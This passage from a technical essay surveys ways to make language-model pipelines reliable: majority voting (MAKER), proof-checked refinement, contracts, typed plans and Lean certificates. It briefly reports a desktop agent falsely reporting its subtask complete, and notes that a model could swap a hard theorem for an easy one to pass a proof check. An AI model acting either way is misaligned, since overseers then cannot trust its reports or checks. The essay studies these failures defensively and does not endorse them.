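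Specifications don't benefit in the same way, because each project needs its own and few outsiders read it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specification, modeling and the choice of assumptions become the bottleneck. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in this claim, but Hall's figures from two decades earlier also support it, with 137 specification errors in a single well-run project.

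In the loan pipeline, a model could now write proofs for steps 2 and 3 in minutes, and a kernel could check them. The bank would gain almost nothing, because those steps were unlikely to fail anyway. Step 1 would still misread 2% of accounts. Like the archive parser in lean-zip, it takes in untidy data from outside and passes it to code that assumes it is correct. The lean-zip developers could still prove their parser correct, but nobody has a comparable proof for a call to a language model.

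## The view that small steps and voting can make a fallible model reliable

Although nobody can prove a call to a language model correct, a system can make the same call several times and take a vote on the answers. If the model usually gets a small step right, and its mistakes differ from one try to the next, the vote will be right far more often than a single answer. People who hold this view accept that the model will make errors and design the surrounding system so that few errors reach the output. Their best evidence is a 2025 experiment in which a small, cheap model made more than a million consecutive moves in a puzzle without a mistake.

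### Von Neumann's unreliable machines

The idea is almost as old as electronic computing. In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, John von Neumann asked how to build a dependable machine from parts that each fail with some probability $\varepsilon$. One of his basic parts was the majority organ, which has three inputs and outputs whatever at least two of them carry. If each input is wrong with probability at most $\eta$, then, again by the union bound, the output is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon + 3\eta$, so errors can accumulate along a chain of organs.

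But if the three inputs come from three copies of the same circuit that fail independently, a wrong output requires a fault in the organ itself or two wrong inputs at once, and the bound falls to $\varepsilon + 3\eta^2$. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and $\eta = 5\%$, the bound is 1.75% instead of 16%. In this favorable case, a machine can keep its error level near $\varepsilon$ however long the chain is, provided that $\varepsilon$ is below one in six. Above that threshold, the probability of a wrong output drifts towards 50%.

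Two problems remained. The last organ can always fail, so the final error never drops below $\varepsilon$, and tripling the circuit at every stage takes too many parts (about $10^{76}$ for a chain of 160 operations). Von Neumann solved both by sending each message along a bundle of lines. The bundle signals "yes" when at least 93% of its lines are on and "no" when at most 7% are, and after each operation a further layer of organs brings the bundle back towards all on or all off. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, he calculated that a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions in 2.7% of operations and a bundle of 10,000 lines in fewer than one in a billion. Von Neumann argued that the redundancy has to grow only with the logarithm of the circuit's size, and Dobrushin and Ortyukov later proved it rigorously, according to *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*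 (2023).

Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors, which he considered impractical with the components of his day. One advantage of language models is that an ordinary program can count their votes with practically no risk of a mistake, whereas von Neumann's error-correcting components were as unreliable as the rest of the machine. This is a large part of why three or four votes can be enough where his design needed thousands of lines.

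### How MAKER works

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues built a system called MAKER on this principle and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing any disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks takes $2^D - 1$ moves. Language models that wrote the whole solution in one response used to lose accuracy quickly as the stack grew. In *Lost in Context* (2026), for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 96% of puzzles with 6 disks but only 2% with 12.

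MAKER handles each move as follows.

1. An ordinary program sends the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns a single move and the position that results from it. It sees nothing of the earlier history.
2. The program discards any response that is too long or in the wrong format and asks again. It makes no attempt to repair the response.
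3. The program counts identical answers until one of them has $k$ more votes than any other. It then accepts that answer and gives the new position to the next call.

The second rule guards against responses like the one at step 539,011, which treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 lay on top of it. The model therefore found three legal moves where the instructions promised exactly one, and it repeated the same reasoning until it reached its limit of 2,048 tokens (the word fragments in which models write). Such responses are rare, but Meyerson and colleagues found an error rate of around 10% for responses longer than about 700 tokens, compared with on the order of 1 in 1,000 for short ones. Because each call covers only one move, discarding a response wastes little work.

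### The arithmetic of voting

Let $p$ be the probability that a single call gives the right answer, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong calls agree on the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. It contains $k$ more right votes than wrong ones. Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and vice versa. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and its probability is that of the original times $\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k$. Every winning sequence has exactly one such partner, so this factor is also the ratio between the chances of losing and winning the whole vote. Therefore

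$$\Pr[\text{step correct}] = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}, \qquad \Pr[\text{all } s \text{ steps correct}] = \left(1+\left(\tfrac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

With $k = 1$ the first formula gives back $p$, since the first answer wins immediately. For a model that is right 99% of the time and a task of a million steps, the numbers are:

| Margin $k$ | Chance that a step goes wrong | Expected wrong steps | Chance of a perfect run |
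|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | about $10^{-4365}$ |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 102 | about $10^{-44}$ |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.03 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Each extra vote of margin divides the error rate by about 99, so the task can become 99 times longer at the same risk. In general, keeping the chance of failure below a small $\delta$ takes a margin of roughly

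$$k \approx \frac{\ln(s/\delta)}{\ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)},$$

which grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. At $k = 5$, the same model would have a 90% chance of completing a billion steps. The average number of votes per step is close to $k/(2p-1)$, so the million-step task at $k = 4$ needs about 4.1 million calls, and the calls for any one step can run at the same time.

All this depends heavily on $p$. At $p = 0.6$, completing a million steps with 90% probability requires a margin of 40 and about 200 votes per step. If a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, a larger margin only makes the wrong result more certain. When the wrong answers are scattered, the right answer can win without a majority, as long as it is more common than each wrong answer.

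A better voting rule would not stop the number of calls per step from growing with the logarithm of the task's length. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) constructs a family of tasks on which this growth is unavoidable for any method that can only sample answers at the current step, gets no signal about whether they are right, and cannot go back. A perfect checker removes the growth, because the system can retry each step until the checker accepts an answer. For a model with a 1% error rate, this takes 1.01 tries per step on average.

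### Why one decision per call

Voting would also be possible with larger pieces of work, but the votes would stop agreeing. If one call makes $m$ decisions, its answer is right with probability $p^m$, and the wrong answers can go wrong in many different places. Meyerson and colleagues derive an expected cost for the whole task of about

$$\frac{c\,s\,k}{p^{\,m-1}(2p-1)},$$

where $c$ is the cost of one decision by the model. The factor $p^{m-1}$ in the denominator makes the cost grow exponentially with $m$. For $p = 0.99$ and a fixed margin, 10 decisions per call cost 9% more than one, 100 decisions cost 2.7 times as much, and 1,000 decisions cost about 23,000 times as much.

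So the formula gives a strong reason to avoid long calls, but only a weak reason to make calls as small as possible. It also overstates the cost of medium-sized calls. In the formula, ten decisions cost ten times as much as one, but a program that grouped them in one call would have to send the rules only once.

The formula also assumes that $p$ stays the same however much work a call contains, which favors long calls. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) tested this with chains of small calculations in which each step uses the previous result. The same 24 steps appeared once as a complete task and once as the first half of a 48-step task. The model did worse on those steps in the longer task in 65 of 100 problems, better in 17, and the same in 18.

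### A million moves without an error

Before the main experiment, Meyerson and colleagues measured how often different models got single moves wrong, then used the cost formula to choose among them. The cheapest suitable commercial model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does no extended reasoning before it answers. Some reasoning models made fewer errors per move, but not enough to justify their price. In two runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, gpt-4.1-mini got no move wrong both times. The formula gave a margin of $k = 3$ for a 95% chance of success.

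They then ran the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, and every move was correct. The great majority of steps needed only the minimum three votes, and after that the number of undecided steps fell exponentially with each round, as the theory predicts. A weaker rule that accepts the first answer to collect three votes would have given the same result.

One step, number 10,241, needed 18 rounds. The correct move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In two wrong responses that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, took disk 14 to be on top when it was really disk 2, and moved disk 13 there. The two responses contain the same illegal move but write the resulting position differently, so the program counted them as separate candidates. This split the wrong vote and made it easier for the right answer to win. (Shared errors of this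 kind were more common than independent errors would have been, above all before the program discarded suspicious responses, and they need a discussion of their own.)

### What the designers supplied

The model had a great deal of help. The designers made each step a single move, and every prompt contained a complete strategy with two rules. The strategy was to move disk 1 one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The program ran for a preset number of moves and rejected any position that did not contain each of the disks from 1 to 20 exactly once. It could also check whether answers agreed by comparing them character by character, because each step has exactly one correct answer in a fixed format. Two correct summaries of a contract, by contrast, would almost never match exactly.

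A short program could therefore have made all the moves with very little computation. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, but they wanted to measure how reliably a model can carry out instructions, separately from its ability to find a good plan, and a puzzle with known answers is convenient for that. The puzzle already satisfied two of the three premises from the first section, because its steps have exact specifications and mathematicians have proved that the procedure works. The experiment tested only the remaining premise, that the error rates can be made small enough.

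Prescribing the strategy may also have made the errors more regular. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes failures at long tasks with a formula for how small random errors accumulate. When three models added long numbers without a prescribed method, the formula fitted two of them and failed completely for Gemini Pro, possibly because that model used different methods for different lengths. When the prompt required a fixed procedure for working through the digits, the formula fitted all three. A designer needs this regularity to calculate $k$ in advance.

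The loan pipeline has no such procedure for its first step, reading the accounts. If the model's 2% error rate came from random slips, voting with $k = 3$ would reduce it to about 1 in 118,000. But if the errors come from companies whose accounts the model misreads nearly every time, perhaps because they report operating profit in an unusual way, voting will usually select the wrong figure for them and the error rate will stay at about 2%.

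### Harder puzzles and less regular tasks

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found exactly this problem in another puzzle. Checkers Jumping has $n$ red and $n$ blue pieces at opposite ends of a row with one empty cell, and the two groups have to change places by sliding and jumping. It takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. The prompts again contained an optimal strategy, and voting again required a margin of three. These are the success rates for OpenAI's o4-mini:

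| Pieces of each color | Moves | One call per move | With voting | With LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

A method that completed a million moves in one puzzle failed to complete 195 in another. The model's error rate was near zero on most moves but above half on a few, where more votes cannot help. It typically made these errors by dropping one letter when copying a long row of identical letters. The difficulty was also hard to predict from the size of the puzzle. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every run with 14 pieces of each color, none with 15, and 96% with 16.

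Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, gives up some of the isolation between steps. The model first generates several independent answers to the current step, which are accepted if they all agree. If they differ, the model generates the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and a vote among these longer answers decides the disputed move. On the hardest move with 15 pieces, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier. The improvement takes more tokens, about 7.0 million per solution for o4-mini with 13 pieces, against 1.5 million for plain voting. It also undermines the principle that the smallest step is the safest, though not the broader idea that a system can correct errors by combining several fallible answers.

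Both puzzles have known algorithms. In a preliminary experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, the model chose the decomposition itself. Their program prompted gpt-4.1-mini to split a multiplication into two simpler problems and specify how to combine the results. It repeated the split where necessary and used voting at every stage. With enough votes, the system solved all its test problems with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But multiplication has a standard decomposition that is taught in school, and an answer is still a single number that a program can compare exactly.

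The gains are smaller, or harder to attribute, in work closer to ordinary use. Zhao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 70 chains of 16 mathematics problems, in which each problem uses the previous answer. The model got 65 final answers right with a single call per chain, and all 70 with one call per problem plus a check by the model. The five-chain difference could be due to chance, and the check may have helped as much as splitting the chains into separate calls. Their test of calculations with 16-digit numbers shows more clearly that errors still accumulate in a very strong model. GPT-6 Astra got 4.9% of single steps wrong. At that rate, 45% of 16-step chains would be expected to succeed, and 51 of 100 did.

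Other systems divide up tasks for which nobody could write down a complete procedure. *AutoMOOSE* (2026) splits the setup and running of physics simulations among specialized agents. It produced valid input files for all 8 test tasks every time, while Claude Opus 4.8 on its own averaged 5. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports completing every task in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs on a phone, with a system that separates planning from acting and verifies each action. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which has different models vote on business tasks, is the most similar to MAKER. In the first two systems, the designers chose the roles by hand and added checks, so the systems' success is evidence for careful engineering in general more than for voting.

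Dividing a task into small steps can also do harm. *OS-Marathon* (2026) tested agents on long, repetitive desktop jobs such as filing expense receipts, and found that handing out the subtasks one at a time made results worse unless the agents also received a demonstration. In one run, the agent for the fifth subtask deleted receipts it had already uploaded, failed to find them again and gave up. The next agent started from this damaged state, misread its instructions and reported its subtask as complete. Unlike a Hanoi position, the state of a desktop computer can't be written in one line of text that contains everything the next call needs.

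### Why the result is an estimate

Part of the argument is a proof, since the union bound holds even when errors at different steps are correlated. But the error rates $e_i$ that it adds up, one for the vote at each step, come from the voting formula, which assumes that the votes on one step are independent and that each has the same known probability of being right. Von Neumann made a similar assumption about his components and called it unrealistic, because a part may fail more often on some inputs than on others, and its reliability may change with time.

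No one could check the $e_i$ by direct measurement either. For a 95% chance of completing 1,048,575 moves, the error rate after voting has to be about 1 in 21 million. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take about 63 million voted steps without an error, or 60 times as many as the puzzle contains. Designers therefore measure the much larger error rate of single calls and extrapolate with the formula.

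Extrapolating from average error rates can miss a single bad step. If the Hanoi puzzle had contained one position that gpt-4.1-mini nearly always misread in the same way, like the bad moves in Checkers Jumping, the run would almost certainly have failed. A random sample of 10,000 moves had less than a 1% chance of including that position, and even if it had, one more error would not have noticeably changed the estimate of $p$. Meyerson and colleagues had to run the whole puzzle to find out that it had no such step.

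## The view that the model should propose and a proved program should decide

A vote compares a model's answers only with one another, so a mistake that the model makes nearly every time will win. An ordinary program can compare each answer with a fixed rule. Some researchers therefore let the model propose anything and have a program accept the proposal, reject it or carry it out. Their guarantees concern only that program. If someone has proved it correct, the guarantees hold however bad the model is, although the program will accept very few of a bad model's proposals.

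Proof checkers already work like this. Claude wrote the proofs about the fuzz-tested libraries, and Rocq's kernel checked whether they were valid. Extending this to other tasks requires a rule that a program can apply and that is strict enough to be useful. Such rules are easiest to find in programming, where a model can follow the refinement laws that Back and Morgan wrote for people.

### Refinement with a model making the choices

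In the square root derivation, a programmer who started the upper limit at $n$ instead of $n+1$ would have had a false obligation to prove. *Towards Large Language Model Aided Program Refinement* (Cai, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 and Copilot made the same mistake. Both wrote programs that search for the square root of a real number $N$ between 0 and $N$, which fails when $N$ is between 0 and 1 (the root of 0.25 is 0.5). When the researchers pointed this out, GPT-4 wrote a different program that never stops for some inputs, such as 5, because the estimate settles on a value that doesn't satisfy the loop's exit condition.

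Their tool, LLM4PR, has the model choose refinement steps instead of writing the program in one go.

1. The user supplies a formal precondition and postcondition. A model can draft them, but a person has to check the draft.
2. The model picks a refinement law and fills in whatever the law leaves open, such as the expression in an assignment or the condition that separates two cases.
3. The tool works out the obligation that this choice creates, and automatic theorem provers try to prove it.
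4. If they succeed, the tool applies the law and generates specifications for the remaining pieces. If they fail, the model sees the error and tries again. After repeated failures the tool goes back a step, and the model can choose another law.

For the square root, this reproduced the first section's derivation, including the correct upper limit of $N+1$, but with real numbers instead of whole numbers.

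The evaluation used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, and the researchers could express 157 of them formally. EvalPlus contains the same tasks with more than 80 times as many tests.

| Method | Tasks | Passed HumanEval | Passed EvalPlus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a description in English | 164 | 145 | 128 |
| GPT-4 with the description and a formal specification | 157 | 148 | 142 |
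| LLM4PR with a formal specification | 157 | 150 | 150 |

Working from descriptions alone, GPT-4 wrote 17 programs that passed the original tests but failed the harder ones, while LLM4PR wrote none. But GPT-4 closed most of the gap once it had the formal specification, and LLM4PR's version of the model had also been trained further on examples from Morgan's textbook, so it is hard to tell from these results how much the refinement laws themselves contributed. The human work went into checking all 157 of GPT-4's translations of tasks into formal specifications, of which only 115 were correct. Without that check, LLM4PR could have proved programs correct against the wrong specification in up to 42 cases.

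In *Automated program refinement*, Cai, Hou and colleagues (2025) extended the method so that the tool can also build new refinement laws. They report more robust code and shorter verification times. According to the web page for the tool, *Refine4LLM*, the experiments used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024.

Li, Mandell and Pan (2026), in *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement*, apply the idea to the code engineers use to design chips. A circuit may run forever, so they wrote 26 new core laws for programs that must behave correctly at every moment rather than at the end. In one example, a circuit computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers in its registers. The model proposes an invariant, and Dafny checks that it holds when the circuit starts and that it implies the condition the contract requires throughout. An ordinary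 program then writes the specification for a single clock cycle, which requires the cycle to preserve the invariant. In this simplified example, the contract requires only that the greatest common divisor never change. A circuit that did nothing would satisfy it, so the researchers prove separately that a certain quantity keeps shrinking until the two registers are equal.

Their system solves about as many benchmark tasks as agents that write a whole design and then simulate it, but a solved task is stronger evidence that the design is correct. Li and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, among model-written designs that pass every test in a widely used benchmark, 44.2% fail formal verification.

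A prover also rejects some correct code. In *LLM-based Program Synthesis in Correctness-by-Construction Engineering*, Kodetzki, Grimm and colleagues left the structure of each program to a person and had models write only the assignments and method calls, which a prover called KeY then checked. Four models released in 2026 attempted 57 such tasks ten times each. KeY verified 79% of the attempts by Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the four, and between 67% and 72% for the others. An older synthesis method without a language model solved 6 of the 57 tasks. Of the models' 2,280 attempts, 643 failed. The model returned no code in 261 of these, faulty code in 295, and correct code in the other 87, which failed because the code called a recursive function that KeY could not reason about.

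Most tasks in this experiment came out right in all ten attempts or in none, so voting across attempts would have helped little. The prover at least turns a wrong answer into a visible failure.

The program that decides must also prevent the model from changing the problem it was given. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) uses a model to help prove that a compiler's optimized code refines the original. A program splits each proof into cases, settles those where the original code's behavior is undefined (so any result is acceptable), and leaves gaps for the model to fill. The program accepts the completed proof only if Lean's kernel accepts it, it contains no command telling Lean to accept a claim without proof, and the theorem and both pieces of code are unchanged. Without the last condition, a model could replace a hard theorem with an easy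 one and prove that instead.

### Grammars and contracts

Few tasks outside programming come with a formal postcondition, but designers can at least check the form of a reply. A model writes one token at a time, and before each choice a program can use a grammar to remove every token that could not continue a valid reply. In the loan pipeline, a valid reply might be two decimal numbers and a unit. The model then cannot answer in prose or leave out the interest, and this can be established without statistics. But it can still return last year's profit. If the accounts don't state a figure and the grammar doesn't allow "not found", the model has to output a made-up one.

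Leoveanu-Condrei (2025), in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*, considers grammars a promising addition to contracts, which are more demanding. "DbC" stands for Design by Contract, Bertrand Meyer's practice of attaching preconditions and postconditions to each part of a program. The paper applies them to each call to a model. The system first checks that the input has the right type and meets the precondition. The model then writes its output, and the system checks the type and the postcondition. If a check fails, the model receives the error message along with those from earlier attempts, and tries again up to a fixed limit.

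Leoveanu-Condrei describes satisfying such a contract as probabilistic and gives each Hoare triple a success rate, which is the share of runs in which every check passes. When ordinary code performs a check exactly, this rate is the probability of getting an acceptable output, and any output that passes is certain to satisfy the condition. A low success rate therefore makes a system slow or unhelpful but, unlike the error rates in the voting formula, does not make its accepted outputs less trustworthy.

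That advantage disappears if the system uses outputs that failed. Leoveanu-Condrei's design always runs a fallback step, which can return either a safe default or the raw output, so a failed contract never stops the system. When it returns the raw output, later components can't assume the postcondition, and the law of composition doesn't apply. This may be a sensible choice for a chatbot, but a bank would want the pipeline to stop.

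The paper also estimates the overall success rate by grouping the checks into families and multiplying the families' success rates, although it acknowledges that the families may depend on each other.

### Plans assembled from typed parts

A contract on each call does not restrict which calls the model makes or their order. *PlanCompiler* (Harikumar, 2026) restricts both, for tasks such as loading a table, filtering it, storing it in a database and exporting the result. People write the parts in advance and list them in a registry with each part's input and output types. The model is given the registry and the task. It chooses parts, sets their parameters and writes down how they connect, and is not called again.

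A program then runs seven checks on the plan:

- every part is in the registry;
- every connection joins two parts of the plan;
- the output type of each part fits the input type of the next;
- the plan contains no cycle;
- no part is left unconnected;
- every part after the first has exactly one input;
- every required parameter has a value.

If the plan passes, a compiler puts the prewritten code together in the right order. The model never writes the code that runs, so it can't call a function that doesn't exist.

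Harikumar tested this on 300 tasks. In four sets of increasing length, PlanCompiler succeeded on 100%, 100%, 88% and 96% of tasks at the first attempt. On a set with misleading table layouts, it solved 44 of 50 tasks, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet, which wrote the code themselves, solved 20 and 26. All 300 tasks cost 36 cents with PlanCompiler, \$2.14 with GPT-4.1 and \$18.39 with Claude. The comparison somewhat favors PlanCompiler, since the tasks suit the registry and stronger models than these two were available. The benchmark program also repaired malformed connections by linking the parts in the order listed, so several of the seven checks had few errors left to detect.

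The checks establish that a plan's parts fit together, but not that the plan does the task. For example, the validator confirms that a filter has a condition without checking whether the condition makes sense. During development, a plan for sorting in descending order could omit the direction, and the program would sort in ascending order without warning. Harikumar made the direction a required parameter, which catches the omission but not a wrong direction.

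Some of the remaining failures came from the most flexible part in the registry, which runs any database query the model writes. When a task required counting items in groups, the model sometimes chose this part over the restricted one meant for such tasks, and the output then lacked the required column of counts. A designer can prevent these failures by removing the flexible part, but then the system can't do the tasks that need it.

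### A small kernel for reasoning about places

*DATUM* (Wang, 2026) checks the content of a model's reasoning about maps, where much of that content is computable. It takes a question, the map data and a model's step-by-step answer, and judges the answer in two stages. Language models first help to transcribe the question and the reasoning into precise, typed statements, such as "the distance from A to B is 3.6 km". A small program with fixed rules, which Wang calls the kernel, then works out the right conclusion from the data, checks each step, and checks whether the confirmed steps imply the conclusion.

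Everyday words for places are often ambiguous, and DATUM keeps a table of permitted readings for each kind of question. One test question asks in which direction the Little Mermaid statue lies from Copenhagen's central station, with north, south, east and west as the options. GPT-4o's response placed the statue both north and east of the station and gave north as the answer. The statue's compass bearing from the station is 44.0°, just inside the northern sector, which ends at 45°. Comparing the raw coordinates gives east instead, because the difference is 0.0344 degrees in longitude and only 0.0201 in latitude. The two readings disagree because a degree of longitude at Copenhagen is little more than half as long as a degree of latitude. The kernel checks the answer under both readings and reports that it holds under one of them.

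On 585 questions with reasoning by GPT-4o, DATUM reached a verdict in 87% of cases and gave a reason for leaving the rest undecided. In the cases it decided, its F1 score for detecting wrong conclusions was 0.95. F1 combines the share of wrong conclusions that a checker finds with the share of its alarms that are justified, and 1 is perfect. Language models acting as judges scored between 0.44 and 0.81. With DATUM's error reports, the model corrected 103 of 124 wrong conclusions, compared with 72 to 84 with the other methods.

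The kernel applies its rules exactly, so the main weak point is the transcription. When Wang had five other models transcribe only the reasoning, F1 stayed at 0.95 or 0.96. When they also had to state the question formally, F1 stayed at 0.95 with Gemini 4 Argon but fell to between 0.86 and 0.89 with the other four. A table of readings also covers only the ambiguities somebody thought of. Wang acknowledges that any other ambiguity passes unnoticed, and the kernel may then confirm a misreading of the question.

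### Certificates and what they leave unproved

The most ambitious version of this view would attach a machine-checked certificate to every point in a pipeline where a model's output becomes structured data. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes 22 types of certificate, all written in Lean. An auditor can run Lean's kernel on a certificate and list every assumption behind it without access to the model or its prompts.

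Koomullil distinguishes computational verification from semantic verification. Computational verification shows that an output has a stated property, given the pipeline's inputs, for example that a weighted score is exactly 82.3%. Semantic verification would show that the output is right about the world, for example that a diagnosis is correct. It would require a formal description of the world, and Koomullil doesn't attempt it. The two are equivalent for the integer square root, because the specification is itself about numbers, but computational verification of a medical recommendation would leave almost everything a patient cares about unchecked.

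One type of certificate controls whether the system may release an answer. A model splits the answer into separate claims, each with a weight. For each claim and each retrieved passage, a model estimates how strongly the passage supports the claim and how strongly it contradicts it. Fixed thresholds turn these scores into one of four labels: supported, contradicted, contested (both) or unknown (neither). Let $W^+$, $W^-$ and $W^{\pm}$ be the shares of the total weight that fall on supported, contradicted and contested claims. The system releases the answer exactly when

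$$W^+ \ge \theta_e \quad\text{and}\quad W^- + W^{\pm} \le \theta_r,$$

where the operator chooses $\theta_e$ and $\theta_r$. Lean confirms that if the system released an answer, then $W^- + W^{\pm} \le \theta_r$. The proof is hardly more than a restatement of the release rule, but the rule can catch errors that a score for support alone would miss. In one example, a recommendation scores 95% for support while the drug label that the system itself retrieved contradicts a claim about the patient's kidneys.

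The theorem concerns the labels, and a model supplies the scores behind them. Koomullil lists five such assumptions that neither mathematics nor cryptography can remove:

- The paraphrases that a system treats as equivalent really do keep the meaning of the text, and the edits it treats as significant really do change it.
- The model judges correctly whether a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or has no bearing on it.
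- The separate claims together say the same as the original answer.
- The confidence attached to a reasoning step is no higher than the real probability that the step is right.
- Repeated samples from a model are independent and come from the same distribution.

Whoever runs the system has to support these with measurements on realistic data and repeat the measurements when the model or the documents change. (The second concerns a checker that is itself a model, and such checkers have problems of their own.)

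Koomullil tested the release rule on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several documents, after planting contradictions. The check caught all the planted contradictions and blocked 6.4% of sound answers. At these rates, if 20 of 1,000 answers contained a contradiction, the check would block those 20 and about 63 sound ones. A simpler check based on text similarity had to block 26.6% of sound answers to catch all the contradictions. All six registered predictions came true, but this was a later version of the trial, and Koomullil had rewritten two of the predictions after finding that the originals could not work with these data. Planted contradictions may also be easier to detect than natural ones.

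A second trial tested an agent that works with files in an isolated test environment. The model could only propose actions, such as deleting a file. Each action had a precondition and a postcondition, and a harness carried it out only if Lean confirmed that both held. Koomullil departed from the original plan by injecting unsafe actions directly. The harness blocked 67% of them, compared with 28% for a deny-list, which rejects commands that match forbidden patterns, and none for an agent without any check. The harness blocked no legitimate deletions, but it fell well short of its 95% target.

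A third of the attacks on this harness got through, even though the proofs behind it use no unproved assumptions, not even Lean's standard axioms. Lean proved that each permitted action satisfied its precondition, but the preconditions did not rule out every unsafe action, because the people who wrote them had not thought of them all. Koomullil points out that one can see from the log which preconditions need extending. That helped in the trial because the experimenter knew which actions were attacks. In ordinary use, an unsafe action that satisfies its precondition looks the same in the log as a safe one.

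The same thing happens in a worked example of another certificate, which removes unproved claims from an answer and keeps the rest. A medical answer contains a diagnosis, a drug, how often to take it, an allergy check and a follow-up date. The evidence contradicts the allergy check and does not settle the follow-up date, so the system drops both. It also drops the drug, because ordering it requires a successful allergy check. It then releases the diagnosis and the dose frequency, with a proof that no permitted selection has greater weight. The released answer gives a dose frequency without naming the drug, because nobody had specified that the frequency depends on the drug.

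A third trial found that one theorem's practical use depends heavily on the input. Many systems search for documents by turning each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and comparing the lists. One certificate records whether changes of meaning move the embedding further than harmless paraphrases do. This condition held for 30% of 209 short questions with one embedding model and 20% with another; Koomullil had predicted at least 80% and 60%. Inserting "not" can reverse a question's meaning by changing one word, while a harmless paraphrase may change nearly every word. For long paragraphs, the condition held in 98% to 100% of cases.

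All of this work comes from one author, Koomullil of the company Ascendr, and uses one set of questions and one file system. Koomullil also reports the predictions that failed, which makes the successful ones more believable. However, none of the trials took place in the medical, legal or financial settings the certificates are meant for.

### The loan pipeline with a proved decider

The bank from the first section could adopt such a design. The model still reads the accounts, but it must return a record in a fixed format, containing the operating profit $a$, the interest $b$, their unit, and an exact quotation of the source passage for each number. If the model can't find a figure, it returns "not found". An ordinary program, proved correct in Lean, then checks that both quotations appear in the document, that each number appears in its quotation, and that $b > 0$. If any check fails, the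 answer is "undecided" and an employee reads the accounts. Otherwise, the program compares $a$ with $3b$, which avoids division and rounding.

The guarantee for a positive answer is this sentence:

> If the system answers "met", then the submitted document contains both quoted passages word for word, the number $a$ occurs in the first and the number $b$ in the second, the record gives both in the same unit, $b$ is greater than zero, and $a$ is at least $3b$.

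It holds for every document and every model, provided that the trusted base is sound. That base includes Lean's kernel, the compiler, the computer and the program that extracts text from the bank's PDF files.

The guaranteed sentence does not mention operating profit or interest expense. Suppose a company's operating profit was 12.6 million last year and is 11.2 million this year, with interest of 4 million in both years. The true ratio is 2.8, so the company is in breach. If the model takes the profit from last year's column, the quotation is genuine, the number occurs in it, and 12.6 is more than 12, which is three times the interest. The system then wrongly answers "met", even though the guaranteed sentence is true.

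To conclude that the company meets its loan condition, the bank must also assume that $a$ is the company's operating profit and $b$ its interest expense, both for the right year, in the stated unit and as the loan agreement defines them. This assumption is the postcondition of step 1 in the original pipeline, and no program in the new design proves it. The term "operating profit" may also lack a definition precise enough to prove anything about.

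The checks still reduce the number of wrong answers the bank accepts. Suppose the model misreads 2 accounts in 100, once by inventing a number and once by choosing the wrong column. The program rejects the invented number but accepts the one from the wrong column. If it rejects none of the correct readings, the bank receives 99 answers and one is wrong, an error rate of about 1%. The bank can measure this rate on a sample of accounts that its employees have read.

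The proved part can also grow without adding errors. If the bank's program also converted currencies, applied a different limit to each borrower and calculated ten more conditions from the same two figures, the chance that a company's results contain an error would still be about 1%. If each new condition instead required the model to read another figure, and 1% of the accepted readings of each figure were wrong, that chance could rise to 11%.

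## The view that systems should be built only from bounded, readable steps

The bank's proved program cannot detect that the model took last year's profit, but an employee can by opening the accounts at the quoted passage and checking the year above the column. Some AI safety researchers consider this reason enough to split a task into small steps, even when nobody can prove that any step is right. People can read what each step received and returned, find the one that went wrong, and limit in advance what each step can do. The argument comes mainly from Ought, a nonprofit research lab, and Conjecture, a London company. Both worried about future AI systems too powerful and too opaque to correct.

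### Factored cognition

Ought (2018) studied what it called factored cognition, which splits the thinking behind a difficult answer into small, mostly context-free pieces that people can supervise without knowing the whole problem. *Factored Cognition* explains the hope behind this with a thought experiment. In it, you have 15 minutes to answer a question about a field of physics you have never heard of, which is too little time to learn the basics. But you may delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each, and every copy may delegate to 100 more.

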